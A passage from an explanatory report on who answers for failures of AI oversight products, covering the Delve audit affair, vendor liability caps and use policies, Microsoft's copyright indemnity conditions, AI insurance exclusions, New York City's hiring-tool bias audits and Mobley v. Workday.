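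To recover from Delve, the contractors would probably have to show that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates and that a proper audit would have prevented the theft, in addition to proving that the certificates were false. The attackers got in by taking over the credentials that LiteLLM's makers used to publish new versions. A careful auditor might have noticed that those credentials were poorly protected, or might have found nothing wrong. Like the bank's rejected applicant, the contractors had no contract with the oversight vendor.

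Even a successful claim may not bring them much. ComplianceHub cites a survey of data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which typical payments were $1 to $5 per person. For the 40,000 people in one proposed class, that would total $40,000 to $200,000. The stolen data may include passports and Social Security numbers, which could raise the sum.

A second Delve customer, the AI agent training company Context AI, disclosed a security incident that spring, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. Delve had hundreds of customers, so two incidents are little evidence of whether its customers were less secure than other startups.

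### The rules for auditors, and who checks

US state law already reserves SOC 2 examinations for licensed certified public accountants (CPAs). Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, says in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a licensed CPA who signs boilerplate without doing the work should expect to fail on those reports in peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's work. She says signatories without a licence and CPAs not enrolled in peer review are breaking state law.

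The AICPA's code of conduct also covers most of the arrangements DeepDelver describes. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) applies it to auditors who work with compliance platforms. Auditors must set their own fees, so they may lose their independence if a platform sells a package and controls the price of the audit. Delve's $6,000 package would raise that problem if it included the audit. Under the code, auditors' independence is also threatened if they depend heavily on one platform for clients or if the platform sets their deadlines. Promising a clean audit may count as misleading advertising, and auditors are responsible even if they leave the promise to a vendor.

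These rules bind accountants, but Delve is not an accounting firm and needs no licence to sell compliance software. A state accountancy board therefore has little power over it unless it poses as an auditor. The boards also have no obvious authority over Gradient's ISO 27001 certificates, which do not depend on an accountant's licence. Customers and prosecutors pursuing a platform have to rely on the general law of fraud, contract and deceptive marketing.

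The checks on the auditors are slow. Firms enrolled in the AICPA's programme undergo peer review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Some states tie a firm's licence to peer review. Delaware requires a completed review for renewal, according to its Division of Professional Regulation's *Peer Review Program Information*. The security vendor Lema points out that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that signs reports at high volume could issue hundreds in that time.

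SOC 2 audits are also a small part of what peer reviewers see. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, went through 24,041 peer review records and could confirm 261 firms as SOC 2 auditors. He works for Secureframe, a Delve competitor, but the count doesn't depend on his opinion of Delve.

The AICPA has since conceded that its reviewers could miss this kind of problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a May alert warning that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who see warning signs may now compare about five files from different partners, a check much like the one DeepDelver had done with a text search two months before the alert. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody tailored them to the client, the work does not meet professional standards.

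The alert names neither Delve nor Accorp. After a bad peer review, a firm usually revises its procedures or has an outsider check its work. State boards decide whether to suspend or revoke a licence. In February 2026, a month before DeepDelver's post, an auditor at another firm told the Journal of Accountancy that firms ignoring the standards should be reported to those boards. No board appears to have announced action against Accorp by early December.

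Stronger supervision might have helped less than one would hope. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver compares the Delve case with that of BF Borgers, which audited public companies. Federal inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 Borgers audits they examined, and the Securities and Exchange Commission eventually charged the firm over fabricated audit documents behind more than 1,500 filings. Oliver, a CPA, observes that the consequences were minimal for years. SOC 2 auditors of private companies have no comparable federal inspector.

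### A gap in the rules or a breach nobody caught

If DeepDelver is right about the auditors, the affair is mainly a violation of clear rules. Accountants had a duty to test the controls themselves, and state boards could penalise them for failing to. But nobody had the job of comparing the reports before they leaked. The rules also leave a gap around the platform, because the profession can punish an accountant for signing a conclusion that somebody else wrote but has little power over whoever wrote it. People harmed by a breach at a certified company may also receive no compensation.

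Little of the evidence that would settle the matter is public. The most useful evidence would be the auditors' working papers, which are the dated notes and samples that support each test. If Accorp has these papers for the signed reports, and they predate the signatures, then Delve's account that independent auditors reached their own decisions largely holds, even if the reports were lazily written. If the papers are missing, the auditors broke existing standards. The editing history of the Google documents would show who wrote the test results and when.

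Delve's contracts with the audit firms would show who set the fees and deadlines and whether auditors were free to refuse to sign a report. It would also help to know how often they refused. Licensing and peer review records would show whether the people who signed were entitled to, and whether a peer review was overdue or not yet due. An overdue review would be a failure of enforcement, but if none was due, the timetable is too loose.

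The state boards' complaint files also matter because they could show whether anyone warned a board about these reports before December 2025. If a board was warned and did nothing, it failed to enforce a rule it already had. If no one complained, stronger powers to punish would not have helped much, because the boards would still have been waiting for a complaint from customers who had each seen only one report.

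## What the contracts of AI oversight vendors promise and exclude

Delve's defence that it only prepares the evidence is common in its industry. Vanta, another American seller of compliance automation, publishes terms under which outside firms perform any audit a customer orders through it, and Vanta "bears no responsibility for the quality, accuracy, or completeness" of their work. Clauses like this determine how much of a loss a customer can recover from its oversight vendor when nobody has committed fraud.

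Contracts in other parts of the market have similar clauses. Credo AI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover AI governance software, which records a company's AI systems and the rules they must meet. SafePrompt's *Terms of Service* cover a guardrail against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model will read. Microsoft and AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, rent out AI models along with filters for unsafe content.

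| Seller | Who answers for legal compliance | Accuracy or detection | Limits on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanta | The customer alone | No warranty of accuracy | 12 months' fees, or ten times that for a few kinds of breach |
| Credo AI | Each side for its own activities | No warranty of accuracy or completeness | 12 months' payments, with some exceptions |
| SafePrompt | The customer, which also covers claims against SafePrompt if it breaks the law | No warranty of any kind | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
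| Microsoft | The customer, for any application or agent it builds | The customer must test its applications continuously | Set in each licensing agreement, but the customer's debt for "high-risk use" has no limit |
| AWS | The customer | A warning that output may be inaccurate | For consulting work, AWS repeats it or refunds the fee |

Vanta and Credo AI also exclude lost profits and indirect losses, whichever side suffers them. SafePrompt excludes indirect, consequential and punitive damages.

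Five vendors are too few to show how common such clauses are. Large customers can also negotiate their terms, while a startup that clicks "accept" gets the public version. Under Credo AI's terms, for example, a signed order form overrides the public text.

Vendors' advertising is more definite than their contracts. Lakera, which sells a guardrail, advertises a score of 97.7 percent on a test of prompt-injection detection and tells buyers that its product helps them meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. A guardrail that stopped 97.7 percent of attacks would let through 23 in every 1,000. SafePrompt tells customers that its liability cap still applies when an attack gets past its product. SovereignShield, another small guardrail seller, does not guarantee that it will catch every attack and accepts no liability for indirect losses when one gets through.

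No vendor could honestly promise to stop every attack, but one could promise a minimum detection rate on an agreed set of test attacks and pay the customer if the product fell short. SafePrompt and SovereignShield disclaim any such warranty.

Sellers of compliance documents and assessments also limit their responsibility. Trustways, which generates paperwork for the EU AI Act, does not warrant that a regulator will accept its documents without further work. Kaizen AI Lab, which assesses AI systems, disclaims liability to customers who base compliance decisions on its results without separate legal review.

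Many of the uses these vendors forbid have more to do with business than safety. Vanta forbids customers to use its software to build a rival product. Credo AI forbids customers to publish comparative tests of its product without permission, which makes it harder for other buyers to learn what works. SovereignShield has a better reason for one of its bans, which prohibits reverse-engineering its filter to spread ways around it.

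### Twelve months' fees against a $2.5 million loss

Suppose the bank pays $20,000 a year for its bias monitor. This price is realistic, since AWS lists modules for managing vendors and answering security questionnaires at $10,000 to $22,250 on its software marketplace. A bug then makes the monitor miscalculate the selection rates of men and women for six months. Rejected applicants sue, and the bank settles for $2 million after spending $500,000 on lawyers.

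If the monitor's seller used Vanta's terms, the bank's only remedy for software that does not work as documented would be repair or replacement. The bank might avoid this limit by suing for negligence, but it would then have to show that its losses were direct, and lawyers could dispute whether a settlement with outsiders counts. If the bank won that argument too, it would collect $20,000 of its $2.5 million loss, or 0.8 percent. The tenfold cap would raise the payment to $200,000, but it applies only to breaches of confidentiality, indemnities and prohibited uses.

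The cap can be even lower, because it counts only fees paid in the twelve months before the failure. A customer that pays monthly has paid only $5,000 if the failure happens after three months. Vanta also counts only fees paid "directly to Vanta". Read literally, this sets the cap at zero for a customer that buys through a reseller and pays the reseller, though an arbitrator might reject that reading. Customers must bring claims within a year. Unless they opted out at the start, they must also use private arbitration, so outsiders may never learn how such disputes end.

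Vanta's liability limits apply when its product is merely bad, but not in cases of fraud, intentional misconduct or gross negligence. If Delve had used the same wording and its accuser were right, customers could have sued for their whole loss.

The sellers have a reasonable defence. Vanta states in its terms that its fees would have been "substantially higher" if it had accepted more liability. A seller with 1,000 customers who each pay $20,000 a year has $20 million in revenue. If two of those customers lose $10 million each in a typical year and the seller has to cover the losses, the claims take all of its revenue, and it must double its price or close. The seller also cannot control how customers set up the product. The bank chooses which groups the monitor compares and how large a gap sets off an alert, and it may ignore the alerts.

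This is a strong argument against unlimited liability, but it does not show that the cap should be a year's fees. With a cap of $1 million, the same two failures would cost the seller $2 million. Covering that would add $2,000, or 10 percent, to each customer's price, which many buyers would probably pay. The point about customers' settings also does not apply to bugs in the seller's own arithmetic. A contract could keep the low cap for losses caused by the customer's settings and set a higher one for losses caused by the seller's errors.

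### How an expected use becomes a breach

An acceptable-use policy lists what customers may not do with a product, and the contract makes it binding. Some entries, such as spreading malware, are already crimes. Others cover uses that the seller expects but allows only under conditions the customer may fail to meet.

Suppose the bank builds its own résumé screener on one of Microsoft's models. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services bars customers from making decisions that may seriously affect someone's job opportunities "without appropriate human oversight". Microsoft evidently expects customers to use its models in hiring, but it doesn't define how much oversight is appropriate. The bank assigns a recruiter to approve the model's rejections, which she does at a rate of 400 an hour. If an applicant complains, Microsoft can conclude that this was not appropriate oversight and cut off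 the bank's access. The bank is then in breach of contract before it can argue that the model was at fault.

AWS's policy similarly says customers must assess the risks, test the system and arrange human oversight for "consequential decisions", which include hiring and dismissing people. Customers and their end users are responsible for every decision they make with the service, and for failures to act.

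Breaking such a policy can also cost money. Credo AI's customers must obey all laws that apply to their use of its software. If a court found that the bank's hiring was discriminatory, Credo AI could argue that the bank had broken this rule. If the argument succeeded, the bank's liability to Credo AI would no longer be capped, and the bank would have to cover any claim that outsiders brought against Credo AI because of the breach. Credo AI's own liability would stay capped. The argument might well fail, because the discrimination happened in the hiring software and not in the Credo AI software that kept records about it.

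Microsoft shifts the most liability to customers for what it calls high-risk use, meaning any use in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone or damage property or the environment. Suppose a railway uses a Microsoft service to warn drivers of obstacles on the track, the service fails, and an injured passenger sues Microsoft. The railway must pay the damages Microsoft owes and its legal fees, without limit, even if the passenger claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

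Use policies can help protect a rejected applicant, since a customer that follows the AWS policy will test its system and put a person in charge of it. But the checks on compliance are weak. AWS can ask customers how they comply, and Microsoft may run automated classifiers to look for violations, but a classifier that scans prompts and outputs can't detect whether the recruiter read the résumé. The applicant has no contract with either company and would struggle to enforce the policy herself, although Colorado's AI law gives some use policies legal effect of their own and voids some indemnities.

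A single product can also come with several companies' policies. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), a one-page list from a software seller, attaches rules from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS to the AI features in its products. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a page of terms for other companies' models, lists Anthropic's conditions in addition to Amazon's own. A bank that buys one product may therefore have four or five sets of usage restrictions to follow. Anthropic's commercial terms divide legal compliance more evenly than most, since Anthropic must obey the laws that apply to providing the service and the customer must obey those that apply to using it.

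### Shared responsibility, and who people think is responsible

Cloud companies use a "shared responsibility" chart to show which tasks fall to the provider, the customer or both. The rows list tasks, such as guarding the data centre or managing passwords. The columns list ways of buying the service, from bare rented machines to finished software. The closer the service is to finished software, the more tasks the provider takes on.

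Microsoft has extended this scheme to AI. When a customer builds on a platform such as Azure AI, Microsoft secures the platform, and both sides share responsibility for designing, tuning and integrating the model. The customer is responsible for governance and oversight however it buys the service. The bank would have to write the usage policies, set up reviews and train its staff even if it bought a finished product.

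A chart like this helps the customer find tasks it has forgotten. But if the chart lists tuning as "shared", it doesn't settle who must retest the bank's email guardrail after Microsoft updates the underlying model, and each side may reasonably expect the other to do it. The chart also covers only work, so the customer has to check the contract to find out who pays for a failure.

Under the AWS service terms, when Amazon's consultants build an AI system for a customer, the customer is solely responsible for testing, deploying and maintaining it. The customer must also keep the consultants out of the live system. This restriction makes sense for security, but it prevents the people who know the software best from watching it run. The consultants' work does not count as compliance advice under the terms.

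Many people who work with these products see accountability differently. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their core business. Some were certain that the AI provider was ultimately accountable, wherever its data or components came from. Others thought that so many firms were involved in these systems that it had become unclear who was accountable. Staff in non-technical jobs such as marketing tended to place accountability with outside providers or the compliance department. Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility.

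Ten interviewees also said they had to place "blind faith" in other companies' compliance. Some said that even visiting a supplier's premises would not let them verify how it was run. McCormack and colleagues found their interviewees through their own professional networks, and the counts include only those who raised a subject, so the counts can't be generalized to the whole industry. Still, an employee who believes the provider is accountable has little reason to do the testing the provider's contract leaves to the customer.

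### An indemnity that depends on the filters

Some sellers promise to cover a customer's legal losses, usually from intellectual property claims. Vanta will defend customers against claims that its software infringes a US patent. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment is more generous because it covers what the AI produces. If a photographer or publisher sues a customer over text or images from a covered product, Microsoft will defend the case, but this protection depends on what the customer did beforehand.

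Suppose the bank's marketing department uses a model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to write a brochure, and a publisher claims that two paragraphs are copied from its magazine. The claim would go through these steps:

1. The bank asks Microsoft to take over the defence.
2. Microsoft checks that the claim is of the right kind. The commitment does not extend to trademarks, or to material that the bank knew or should have known was likely to infringe.
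3. The bank must have had the rights to whatever it fed into the model.
4. The bank must not have switched off or evaded the safety systems while producing the brochure.
5. Because customers can adjust the safety settings on this service, the bank must also show that it took every measure in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*.

For a text generator, those measures include standing instructions to avoid copyright infringement. Two filters must be set to block, one for protected text and one for attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The bank must also have tested its application for copied material, dealt with any significant copying it found and kept a report to hand over if someone sues. If the marketing department had written the brochure during an afternoon when it turned off the protected-text filter because it kept blocking quotations, the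 vendor would not have to cover the bank against a copyright claim over the brochure.

Directions on Microsoft (2023), which follows Microsoft's products and licensing, objected early on that the condition about rights to prompt content could serve Microsoft as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card. People often don't know whether they have the rights to everything they paste into a prompt. The condition about the filters is easier to defend, because the customer decides whether they stay on and the indemnity gives it a financial reason to keep them on. But this condition also ties the customer to Microsoft's tools. The bank can add another firm's guardrail, but it loses the indemnity if it replaces the required filters with that guardrail.

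Customers also have to keep up with changes to the conditions. They normally get six months to adopt a new measure, but for a new product or feature the measures can apply from launch. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records four revisions between May and November to the clause on responsible use of its AI, and describes three of them as clarifications. A subscriber keeps the main terms that were in force when it bought or renewed, but must always follow the latest code of conduct.

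The summary can leave out changes. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, found that in June 2026 Microsoft deleted the paragraph naming Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as a product covered by the copyright commitment. That month's summary did not mention the deletion. Copilot Studio was still covered because the page of required measures still named it, but a customer would have had to compare several documents to be sure.

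None of this helps the bank with a rejected job applicant. The indemnity is for intellectual property claims, and hers is for discrimination.

### When the records sit on someone else's platform

To defend its decision about the applicant, the bank needs records of how it was made, and AI agents make those records harder to keep. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) explain this by distinguishing two boundaries. The interface boundary is where a user gives instructions and the software routes the work. The accountability boundary is where someone reviews the result, signs it off and keeps the evidence needed to defend it later. An agent can move the interface boundary to another company's platform without moving the accountability boundary.

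Suppose a bank's personnel system used to reject applicants with less than three years' experience. The rule had an owner, and the system kept its earlier versions and a log of every rejection. Now a recruiter types the rule into an agent that runs on another company's platform. The agent sends the résumés to one outside tool for parsing and another for ranking, then returns a shortlist. The recruiter changes the wording on Tuesday, and a colleague uses a slightly different version on Wednesday. The bank still answers for each rejection, but the instructions are in two people's chat histories, and the platform holds the record of which tool did what.

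Hydari and Muzaffar call the resulting backlog "rule debt". Somebody eventually has to find these informal rules, test them and reconcile them with the bank's official policy. Their work is a theory with illustrations, so it does not measure how much rule debt companies have built up. But the contracts suggest the problem is real. AWS makes customers of its consulting service solely responsible for logs and records in their live systems. That is fair when the logs are in the customer's own account, but much less so when another firm's agent platform holds them.

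A customer that loses access can also lose its evidence of oversight. Credo AI keeps a former customer's data for 30 days after the subscription ends and may then delete it. If the bank changes vendors in March without exporting its files and an applicant sues in June, the bank may no longer have proof of its oversight.

For work like this, Hydari and Muzaffar's theory predicts that firms will hand over tasks that are easy to check and keep those for which they cannot pass on responsibility. The bank could let an outside agent extract dates and job titles from résumés, while making and recording every rejection in its own system. The bank would lose some of the agent's convenience but would have a record of its decisions to show a court.

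### Insurance for what the contracts exclude

The bank's insurance might cover the $2.48 million that the bank could not recover from its vendor, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. An insurer that adds one will not pay for certain injuries or damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted an exclusion it calls "absolute", which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans.

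Much depends on how the exclusion is worded. An exclusion for generative AI may not apply to a résumé screener that only calculates scores, but it probably applies to an agent that writes to applicants. Claims by rejected applicants usually come under a separate policy for employment disputes, so the bank would have to check that policy too. It could find that its vendor's contract and its insurance both exclude the same loss.

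A newer kind of product combines certification with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, with requirements on security, safety, reliability and other risks. An outside auditor checks the seller's controls, and at least once a quarter testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by leaking data or inventing facts. An insurer uses the results to help decide whether to cover the agent and at what price.

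Auditors who issue ordinary certificates keep their fee even if they pass a bad product. This arrangement could correct that weakness, because an insurer who relies on a lax certificate has to pay claims. The incentive to be strict depends on how much of the losses falls on those who set the standard and do the testing. A company that earns money from each policy it arranges, while other insurers pay the claims, would still gain from certifying more customers. The policies also have their own limits and exclusions, so a buyer has to read them as closely as the vendor's contract.

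A defendant's insurance matters most to the rejected applicant when the defendant is small. The bank can pay a judgment from its own funds, but the startup that sold the bias monitor may have less money than her lawyers would spend suing it.

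## Hiring software: New York City's bias audits and Mobley v. Workday

If the bank hires in New York City, it may have to get its screening model audited. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows employers and employment agencies to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. The law places no duties on the company that makes the tool. A federal court in California is considering whether rejected applicants can sue such a company directly.

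### What the New York audit measures

The law covers tools that use AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must engage an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates in the city that it uses the tool. In the notice, the employer must state which qualifications the tool assesses and that candidates can ask for another selection process. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, which goes to the city, not the applicant.

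A vendor may commission an audit and offer it to its customers, but DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says the employer remains responsible for making sure an audit took place. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the vendor can also refuse to take part by citing trade secrets.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, using a formula in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If the bank's model advances 60 of 200 men (30 percent) and 30 of 200 women (15 percent), the women's impact ratio is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.50. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for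 race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

The law sets no pass mark, so the bank would have to publish its ratio of 0.50 but could keep using the model. Publishing it is still risky, because 0.50 is well below the 80 percent mark in the federal guidelines, and a rejected woman could cite the bank's own website in court. Employers with poor results therefore have a reason to look for ways to avoid being covered by the law.

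The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would tell the 58-year-old applicant nothing about her own rejection.

### Two ways the audit can shrink

The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision in only three situations: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Suppose the bank's written policy gives equal weight to the model's score, a skills test and work history. The score doesn't outweigh the other two, so the bank can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to report that conclusion to anyone. If its recruiters in fact reject everyone with a low score, the law does apply, but an outsider would have trouble finding this out.

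The other opportunity lies in the data. The rules let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. In this example, the bank's figures disappear into those of the vendor's other customers:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
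| The bank | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Other customers | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 870 of 3,000 (29%) | 0.97 |
| Pooled audit | 960 of 3,200 (30%) | 900 of 3,200 (28%) | 0.94 |

The bank can post 0.94 on its website even though its own model advances men at twice the rate of women. The audit is accurate for the tool's customers as a group. The difference might come from the cut-off score the bank chose or from the kind of people who apply to banks.

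Pooling has a legitimate purpose, because a firm with 40 applicants a year can't calculate a meaningful ratio for Hispanic women, and a new customer has no records. But the city could require a large employer to publish its own ratio next to the pooled one.

Posted audits have other weaknesses. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods. Some audits reported the make-up of the group that advanced, but that doesn't show whether the tool filtered out qualified people at different rates. For example, if women are 70 percent of applicants and half of those who advance, they advance at a lower rate than other applicants, but an audit that reports only the second figure would not show this.

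### What a missing notice proves

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers soon after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than 5 percent of the employers, and 13 notices.

An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover the one it uses, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Because an outsider can't tell which explanation applies, the numbers don't show that the other 95 percent were breaking the law.

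Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse ratios chose not to post their audits. The study is almost three years old, so its counts don't show how many employers post audits today. A missing notice is still hard to interpret because of how the city defines a covered tool.

### The Comptroller's audit and a tougher city agency

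A regulator could settle the question by asking employers what software they use and how. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that DCWP had rarely done so and called its enforcement "ineffective". The audit covered the two years to June 2025.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested whether complaints reached it by calling the city's 311 hotline to report hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

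The Comptroller's staff also repeated a check that DCWP had made of 32 companies with published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, none yet proved. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. Because the check covered only companies that had published audits, it provides no information about employers that post none.

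DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because a shortage of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most of them never reach the department. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better complaint handling, closer reviews of audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

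Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has since given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. However, most of the priorities WilmerHale describes concern prices and subscriptions, and it isn't clear that the larger budget has yet produced a case under Local Law 144.

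### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use software from Workday, a large American seller of personnel systems, and he says every one of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He says another job closely matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company.

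Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023. He alleged intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which means a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Federal job discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it.

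Her ruling on the revised complaint, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), relied on how the statutes on race and sex, age, and disability discrimination define "employer." All of them include "any agent" of an employer. Courts elsewhere had already held outside firms liable under that wording when an employer delegated one of its traditional functions to them. In one case, the firm ran a retirement plan and calculated benefits from tables that paid women less. Choosing whom to reject is also a traditional function of an employer. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated it to software that recommends some candidates and rejects others, and the midnight rejection made it plausible that no person had been involved.

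Judge Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés. If the law did so, she reasoned, the retirement firm could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations. She did distinguish software that applies an employer's own criteria "in a rote way". A vendor would probably not be liable for a filter that rejects everyone without a nursing licence because the hospital set that requirement.

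At the hearing, Judge Lin had also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer. A vendor sells a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. The lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be, and she concluded that the word "agent" exists to fill this gap. An applicant could still sue the employer for disparate impact, but could recover less, because the federal statute on race and sex discrimination allows punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

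### Who may sue together

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. In a collective action, people with similar claims must sign up to take part, and preliminary approval mainly allows the plaintiff's lawyers to notify them. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge ruled in July that the group included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday had objected that HiredScore was separate and used different algorithms, but the judge left those differences for a later stage.

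More than 15,000 people have joined Mobley v. Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse a separate request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two companies built the disputed features from different data, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the features scored them.

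Workday also points to the applicants' own statements, which describe the same outcomes at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Those outcomes are rejection or silence, which most job applications lead to anywhere, so without a comparison of rejection rates the similarity is not strong evidence that the features made no difference. Testing that would require comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced with the features on and off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the company had handed over contain no ages. An applicant's age might be estimated from a graduation year, but Workday's lawyers could dispute the estimate.

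On 22 June 2026 the judge ruled on later changes to the complaint. She refused to dismiss claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that she also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday denies all the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups.

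So far the court has settled several points of law and no facts:

| Question | What the court has done | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is Workday an employment agency? | Rejected this theory in July 2024 | Only an appeal |
| Did Workday discriminate intentionally? | Dismissed the federal claims in July 2024 | Only an appeal |
| Can a vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Held that it can | Whether Workday acted as one |
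| Is Workday an "indirect employer"? | Did not decide | The whole question |
| Did the software have a disparate impact? | Let the claims proceed | Whether it did |
| Can the older applicants sue together? | Gave preliminary approval in May 2025 | Workday's motion to break up the group |
| Can applicants sue as nationwide classes? | Has not ruled | The plaintiffs' request |
| Can California law protect applicants elsewhere? | Held in June 2026 that it can | Whether Workday broke it |

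The law firm Seyfarth noted that the judge did not need to decide the "indirect employer" theory once she had accepted the agent theory. A trial court's reading of "agent" does not bind other courts, and no judge or jury has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The hearing on the collective and the classes is set for 9 March 2027. If the judge breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, but few would pay for an expert analysis of hiring software over a single lost job.

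### How every part can pass while the whole fails

Workday's point about separate features and settings also raises a problem for auditors. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the bank. A résumé parser from one company rejects files it can't read and passes on 800 men and 680 women, for an impact ratio of 0.85. A ranking model from another company then advances 400 of those men and 289 of those women, also a ratio of 0.85. Each vendor can show an auditor a figure above 0.80. But over the whole process, the bank has advanced 40 percent of the men and 28.9 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.72.

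Two parts of a hiring system can also do harm together when neither does alone. A parser might delete jobs from before 2005 to hide applicants' ages, which seems fair. A ranking model might mark down long gaps in employment, which affects age groups about equally as long as the résumés are complete. Together they would mark down a 58-year-old for a gap of more than a decade that appears only because the parser deleted her earlier jobs.

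Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a similar conflict between definitions of fairness. One vendor hides protected traits from its model, a second aims for equal selection rates, and the employer sets a cut-off that satisfies the 80 percent guideline. Each meets its own standard, but nobody has chosen one for the whole system. They illustrate the consequences with a fictional employer. Midway through the contract, its vendor buys the company behind the matching model, and the model in use is no longer the one described in the fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that certain groups keep failing, the vendor blames the employer's cut-offs and the employer blames the vendor's model. The annual audit doesn't help because it tested the components separately.

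They tested no working system, so their invented case, like the arithmetic above, shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens. An auditor could detect the 0.72 by counting who entered the process and who came out. Local Law 144 doesn't clearly require this count, because it refers to auditing a "tool" and, as Sharma and Molamohammadi observe, doesn't specify whether that means one component or the assembled system.

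### Does discrimination law already close the gap?

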